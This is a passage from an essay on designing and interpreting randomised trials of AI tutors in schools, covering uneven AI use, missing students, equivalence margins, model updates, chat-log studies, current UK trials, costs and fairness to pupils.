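### When use doesn't match the assignment

Suppose that using the AI really changes scores by 0.2 SD. In the AI group 90% of students use it, but so do 40% of the comparison group, on their phones. If it affects both groups' users equally, the measured difference is

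(0.9 − 0.4) × 0.2 = 0.1 SD

The measured effect has halved, so the required sample quadruples, from 73 classes per group to 289, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Dividing the result by 0.5 gives an estimate of the effect of use but also doubles the margin of error, so it doesn't restore the lost precision. Keeping phones out of one lesson a week is much cheaper than recruiting another 216 classes for each group.

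The same arithmetic can show that an effect is too large to believe. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) examines a trial at the University of Maryland with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. But only about 15% of the students with access used it, and about 40% of those used it in only one session. If that 15% also holds for the sections compared, and the whole loss came from using the tutor, users' grades must have fallen by an average of 0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD, enough to move an average student below the first percentile.

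Bartanen sensibly doubts that the tutor did this. Grades depend partly on how strictly each instructor marks, and with only 30 instructors, a few strict ones in the AI group could lower its grades considerably. Giving all students the same test and having it marked independently would remove that problem.

### Exclusions and missing students

Researchers should decide whom to exclude using only information collected before random assignment, such as the September test. Liu and colleagues' first experiment excluded people who scored poorly on practice problems, but only one group was allowed to use AI on those problems. Wu and colleagues' logic-puzzle study excluded some people for misreporting how they had used AI.

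Students who miss the final test are harder to deal with, mainly because their absence can bias the results. The loss of precision is small. If each class of 25 shrinks to 20, the trial still has the precision of about 379 independent students per group, down from about 397. But suppose that 15% of the plain-assistant students miss the test and would have scored 0.5 SD below their classmates. The remaining students' average is then 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 SD too high. If the missing students in the other group are typical, this alone could make the trial underestimate a real loss of 0.2 SD by more than a third. This bias can occur even if both groups lose the same number of students.

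Researchers can at least work out how different the missing students would have to be to overturn a result. The Medly trial lost 27.7% of its AI group and 33.2% of its comparison group, and found a benefit of 0.33 SD. Assuming the missing comparison students would have scored the same as those who stayed, the missing Medly students would have had to score about 1.2 SD below the Medly students who stayed to erase the benefit. A gap that large is unlikely, but a more plausible gap of 0.6 SD would halve the benefit.

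Researchers should also preregister the trial, which means publishing their choice of main outcome, exclusions, comparisons and analysis before they see any results. A funder can help by committing to publish whatever they find. Accelerate, an American organisation that commissioned independent evaluations of classroom AI in 2025–26, promises in *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) to publish a synopsis of every study, including those with disappointing or inconclusive results.

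### Can a trial show that AI does no harm?

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that AI is harmless, a lesson researchers should have learned from the small Logo studies. To claim "no harm", researchers first have to say how large a loss they would tolerate. If they choose 0.1 SD, they can claim that the AI causes no loss that large when the whole 90% confidence interval lies above −0.1. To claim that two conditions are equivalent, they need the whole interval to lie between −0.1 and +0.1. A 90% interval is appropriate because it leaves a 5% chance of error at each end.

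This standard is hard to meet. If a trial with just enough students to detect 0.2 SD finds a difference of exactly zero, its 90% interval runs from about −0.12 to +0.12, so it can't exclude a loss of 0.1. The larger trial, with 73 classes per group and a pretest, would have an interval of about ±0.08. Even then, if the AI truly made no difference, the trial would have only about a 62% chance of excluding a loss of 0.1.

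The hint-giving tutor in Turkey comes close to passing such a test. Its published interval implies a 90% interval of roughly −0.09 to +0.07 SD on the exam students took in the same session. But passing with a margin chosen after seeing the result is weak evidence, and a different margin, such as 0.05 SD, would change the conclusion.

When some people in the AI group don't use AI, or some in the control group do, a trial usually underestimates both benefits and harms. This is especially dangerous here because the trial could miss real harm. If AI use lowers scores by 0.15 SD but the groups' rates of use differ by only 50 percentage points, the measured loss is 0.075 SD, which is inside the margin. The plan should therefore set a minimum difference in use and rule out any claim of "no harm" if the trial falls short of it, regardless of the scores.

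### Studying how students use the AI

Comparing the four groups can show whether it matters which assistant students have, but not whether it matters if they try a problem before asking for help, because students choose that for themselves. In the Medly trial, each extra question a student answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test, but keener students probably answered more questions and would have done better anyway. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* suggests randomising encouragement instead.

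In the plain-assistant classes, a random half of the students could see a reminder to write down a first step before asking. Suppose that, in the logs, students with the reminder try first on 60% of problems and students without it on 40%, and that the reminder raises test scores by 0.04 SD. If the benefit is proportional to how often students try first, then always trying first would raise scores by 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2 SD compared with never trying first.

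This assumes the reminder affects scores only by making students try first. It might also make them read the question more carefully, and the calculation would then overstate the effect of trying first.

Weak encouragement also requires a very large sample. Without a pretest, detecting a gain of 0.04 SD would take about 9,800 students in each half, and the plain-assistant classes have about 900. With the pretest, 900 would be enough to detect a gain of roughly 0.09 SD. To produce a gain that large, the reminder would have to change what students do on nearly half of all problems, and few reminders do that. Wu and colleagues charged people for help and still didn't clearly change how often they asked.

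A more practical option is an assistant that opens only after the student has entered an attempt. Researchers can then assign some students to this version and others to the plain assistant, and compare the two groups directly. They would still need to read some of the attempts, because students will quickly learn that they can open the assistant by typing a single letter.

### When the model changes

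A company may replace its AI model several times in a school year. If the plain assistant starts giving longer answers in January, the trial's result will average the effects of two different products.

The researchers should use one fixed version of the model until May and keep a record of its instructions and answers. Every month they should give both assistants the same set of exercises and check how often each is wrong and how often the hint tutor gives away a solution. A small change to the instructions can matter as much as a new model, as Khan Academy found with Khanmigo.

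If the provider withdraws the AI version being studied, both AI groups should switch to the new one, with a random half of the classes in each group switching first. A quiz after three weeks would show whether the new version has a different immediate effect. The main analysis should still compare the groups as originally assigned and report what they used and when.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* usefully separates the technology, which changes quickly, from functions such as feedback and from the teaching purpose, which last longer. A finding about withholding solutions until students make an attempt has some chance of holding for a new model, and a much better chance than a finding about one company's chatbot in March.

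### Linking chat records to tests

Fan's paper proposes a research programme studying AI use in ordinary coursework. Students would agree to let researchers link their conversations with an assistant to tests they take without it. They would take one test beforehand to measure what they could already do, one immediately afterwards and one after a delay, and would also be tested on new problems on the same topic. A classifier would label each turn of a conversation by topic and by who did which part of the thinking.

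Two failed pilots shaped this plan. In the first, Fan tried to classify 2,644 descriptions of work tasks by their first verb. On a sample of 100, two people who read the full descriptions agreed well with each other (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the verb rule matched human labels only moderately (0.49). In the second, Fan compared 181 university students' coursework, done with AI available, with their supervised exams. Coursework scores were much higher, but the gap could not be attributed to AI because the tasks, stakes and timing also differed. Fan therefore wants human checks on the classifier, tests designed for the comparison, and a sample in the thousands, large enough to detect effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

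The proposal's main strength is that it measures both what students do with AI and what they can do later without it. But students who hand over their thinking to AI may differ in other ways from those who don't, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. Fan acknowledges this and uses the linked records to find patterns and a separate experiment to test causes. The records would also leave out thinking done on paper and anything a student asks a different chatbot.

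The experiment would randomly assign students to an AI that gives answers, gives hints, comments on their attempts or evaluates those attempts. Because all four groups have AI, the experiment could show whether hints teach more than answers, but not whether either is better than a textbook, so it wouldn't show whether AI builds or erodes skill. Adding the ordinary-feedback group from the imaginary trial would fix this.

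Fan also recommends evaluating the learning modes that AI companies already offer, and found no public evaluation of one by mid-2026. But OpenAI had published early results that March in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). More than 300 college students prepared for exams with ChatGPT's study mode or with ordinary online resources. Those offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but OpenAI detected no difference between the groups in neuroscience.

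OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford on a study similar to Fan's programme, involving nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, it is a randomised trial that combines students' chat records with standardised tests. OpenAI's software also scores conversations for qualities such as persistence and motivation. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company inventing a new measure for its own product.

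Being new doesn't make a measure suspect, since existing ones often miss lasting change. A more basic problem with scoring conversations is that students without the AI have none to score, so only a test that both groups take can show whether access made a difference. OpenAI also plans to deliver some of its standard tests through ChatGPT, but giving them somewhere else would be safer.

### Testing whether people still check claims

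Trattner's 2026 protocol applies similar ideas to judging whether a claim is true. After a first test, it randomly assigns people to four kinds of practice:

- An AI gives its verdict and explanation before the person judges the claim.
- An AI shows evidence and asks for a judgement before giving the same verdict.
- The person checks similar claims without AI.
- The person spends the time on something unrelated.

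One or two weeks later, everyone judges new claims without AI. Trattner gives an invented example in which people who practised with AI get 70% right, people who practised without it also get 70%, and people who did something unrelated get 60%. The AI group learned something, but no more than they would have by practising without AI. If the study had compared them only with the unrelated-task group, it would have missed that practice without AI worked just as well. If it had compared them only with the group that practised without AI, it would have missed that they learned anything.

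Soon after practice, the protocol also switches the AI on and off at random for different claims to measure how much it helps at that moment. This test could itself teach people something, so Trattner suggests that a randomly chosen part of each group skip it.

The protocol requires researchers to set equivalence limits in advance and to call a result unresolved if the interval crosses them. Trattner applies this rule to a study of health claims, in which 474 of 552 American adults returned after about eight days to judge 16 new claims. People who had seen the evidence first had 21% lower odds of a correct judgement than people who had seen the verdict first, with an interval from 38% lower to almost no difference. Most advocates of making users think first would expect the opposite. But Trattner acknowledges that the study could neither establish a difference nor show that the two orders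 were equivalent within 5 percentage points.

The same study broke some of the protocol's other rules. The AI was always available for the first four claims of the immediate test and never for the last four, so tiredness or practice could have affected the gap. The study also had no control group doing an unrelated task. Its assistant was always right, so it couldn't test whether people learn to catch an AI's mistakes. A study meant to inform human oversight of AI would need an assistant that is sometimes wrong.

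A delay of one or two weeks is also short for a claim about lasting skill, and Trattner recommends later tests for tools that people will use repeatedly. The protocol's warning about the number of test items applies to mathematics too. If a test has only three problems, the result may depend on those three, even with thousands more participants.

### Is such a trial affordable?

The imaginary trial needs 73 schools for more than a year. That is a lot, but the EEF's Maths-Whizz trial had 64. In November 2026 the EEF invited schools to join three trials of AI and learning, planned for spring and summer 2027. Eedi has also begun a trial with Google DeepMind, which Eedi's *Launched* describes:

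| Trial | What it compares | Test | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verian, Year 9 mathematics | Gemini's guided mode; usual homework support | In class, with six weeks of homework | Up to 51 schools |
| Behavioural Insights Team, Year 10 science | Guided AI; standard AI; no AI | One to two weeks after a revision session, unaided | Up to 63 schools |
| University of Leeds and partners, Year 9 biology | AI tools; no AI | About three weeks later | Up to 20 schools |
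| Eedi and Google DeepMind, mathematics in Years 8 to 10 | Four groups, with a restricted AI tutor | An outside mathematics test, in a 12-week trial | 1,525 students in 10 schools |

The science trial comes closest to the most important comparison because it has guided AI, standard AI and no-AI groups, but it will provide little evidence about the effects of a year of use. Eedi's trial has about 380 students per group, which is nearly enough to detect an effect of 0.2 SD if it randomises individual students. If it randomises whole classes, and the assumptions above hold, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger without a pretest. None of the four has an announced plan for an unaided test months after the AI use ends, which would be fairly easy to add.

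The EEF's research fund is worth £2.5m, according to Kenney (2026) in *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*. Schools Week's *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* reports that the government wants AI tutoring tools in English schools by the end of 2027, and thinks they could support up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. The whole fund comes to less than £6 for each of those pupils, so a school system that can afford the tutors can also afford to study their effects.

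### Is it fair to the students?

Nobody knows yet whether the tutor is useful or the chatbot harmful, but some parents will object that the trial withholds the tutor from half the classes, and others that it gives the chatbot to a quarter of them. School systems already give or withhold AI without a trial. Accelerate notes that New York City and Los Angeles have moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms, while Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students.

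An independent committee should see the results of an unaided test in January and stop any condition that is clearly doing serious harm. After the October test, the comparison classes can have whichever assistant worked best. Families should be able to refuse the use of their children's data without penalty. Teachers should never see the chat records, because students shouldn't lose marks for admitting confusion to an AI tutor. Fan proposes similar protections and adds that classifiers may misread multilingual or disabled students. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has independently analysed the risks of AI Leap, the national programme behind the Estonian trial.

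Leaton Gray (2026), in *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession*, worries that England has become very good at answering the wrong questions, and that better evidence about interventions doesn't by itself overcome disadvantage. She is right that we can't use a trial to decide what schools are for. If a chatbot raises scores but leaves students with less contact with teachers, we can't tell from the scores whether the gain is worth the loss. But a school that wants students to think for themselves still needs to know whether its tools help them do it.

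### Will the answer arrive too late?

The trial takes 13 months from the first test to the last, and recruitment and analysis would probably bring it to two years. By then the assistant it tested may be obsolete. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* proposes that teachers run repeated small trials, each taking a few weeks, so that the evidence can keep up with the products. The company that makes Medly paid for the paper's example trial and gains from faster approval, but the idea is still good.

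Small trials aren't enough on their own, however. A four-week trial can't measure what students remember after four months, and repeating a trial that loses 31% of its students doesn't make it more reliable if the losses stay the same. Schools could repeat the end-of-topic comparison each term with the latest assistants, while researchers use the long trial to check whether those early differences predict the scores in October. If they do, later researchers can put more trust in quick results, but if they don't, running more four-week trials won't answer the question.
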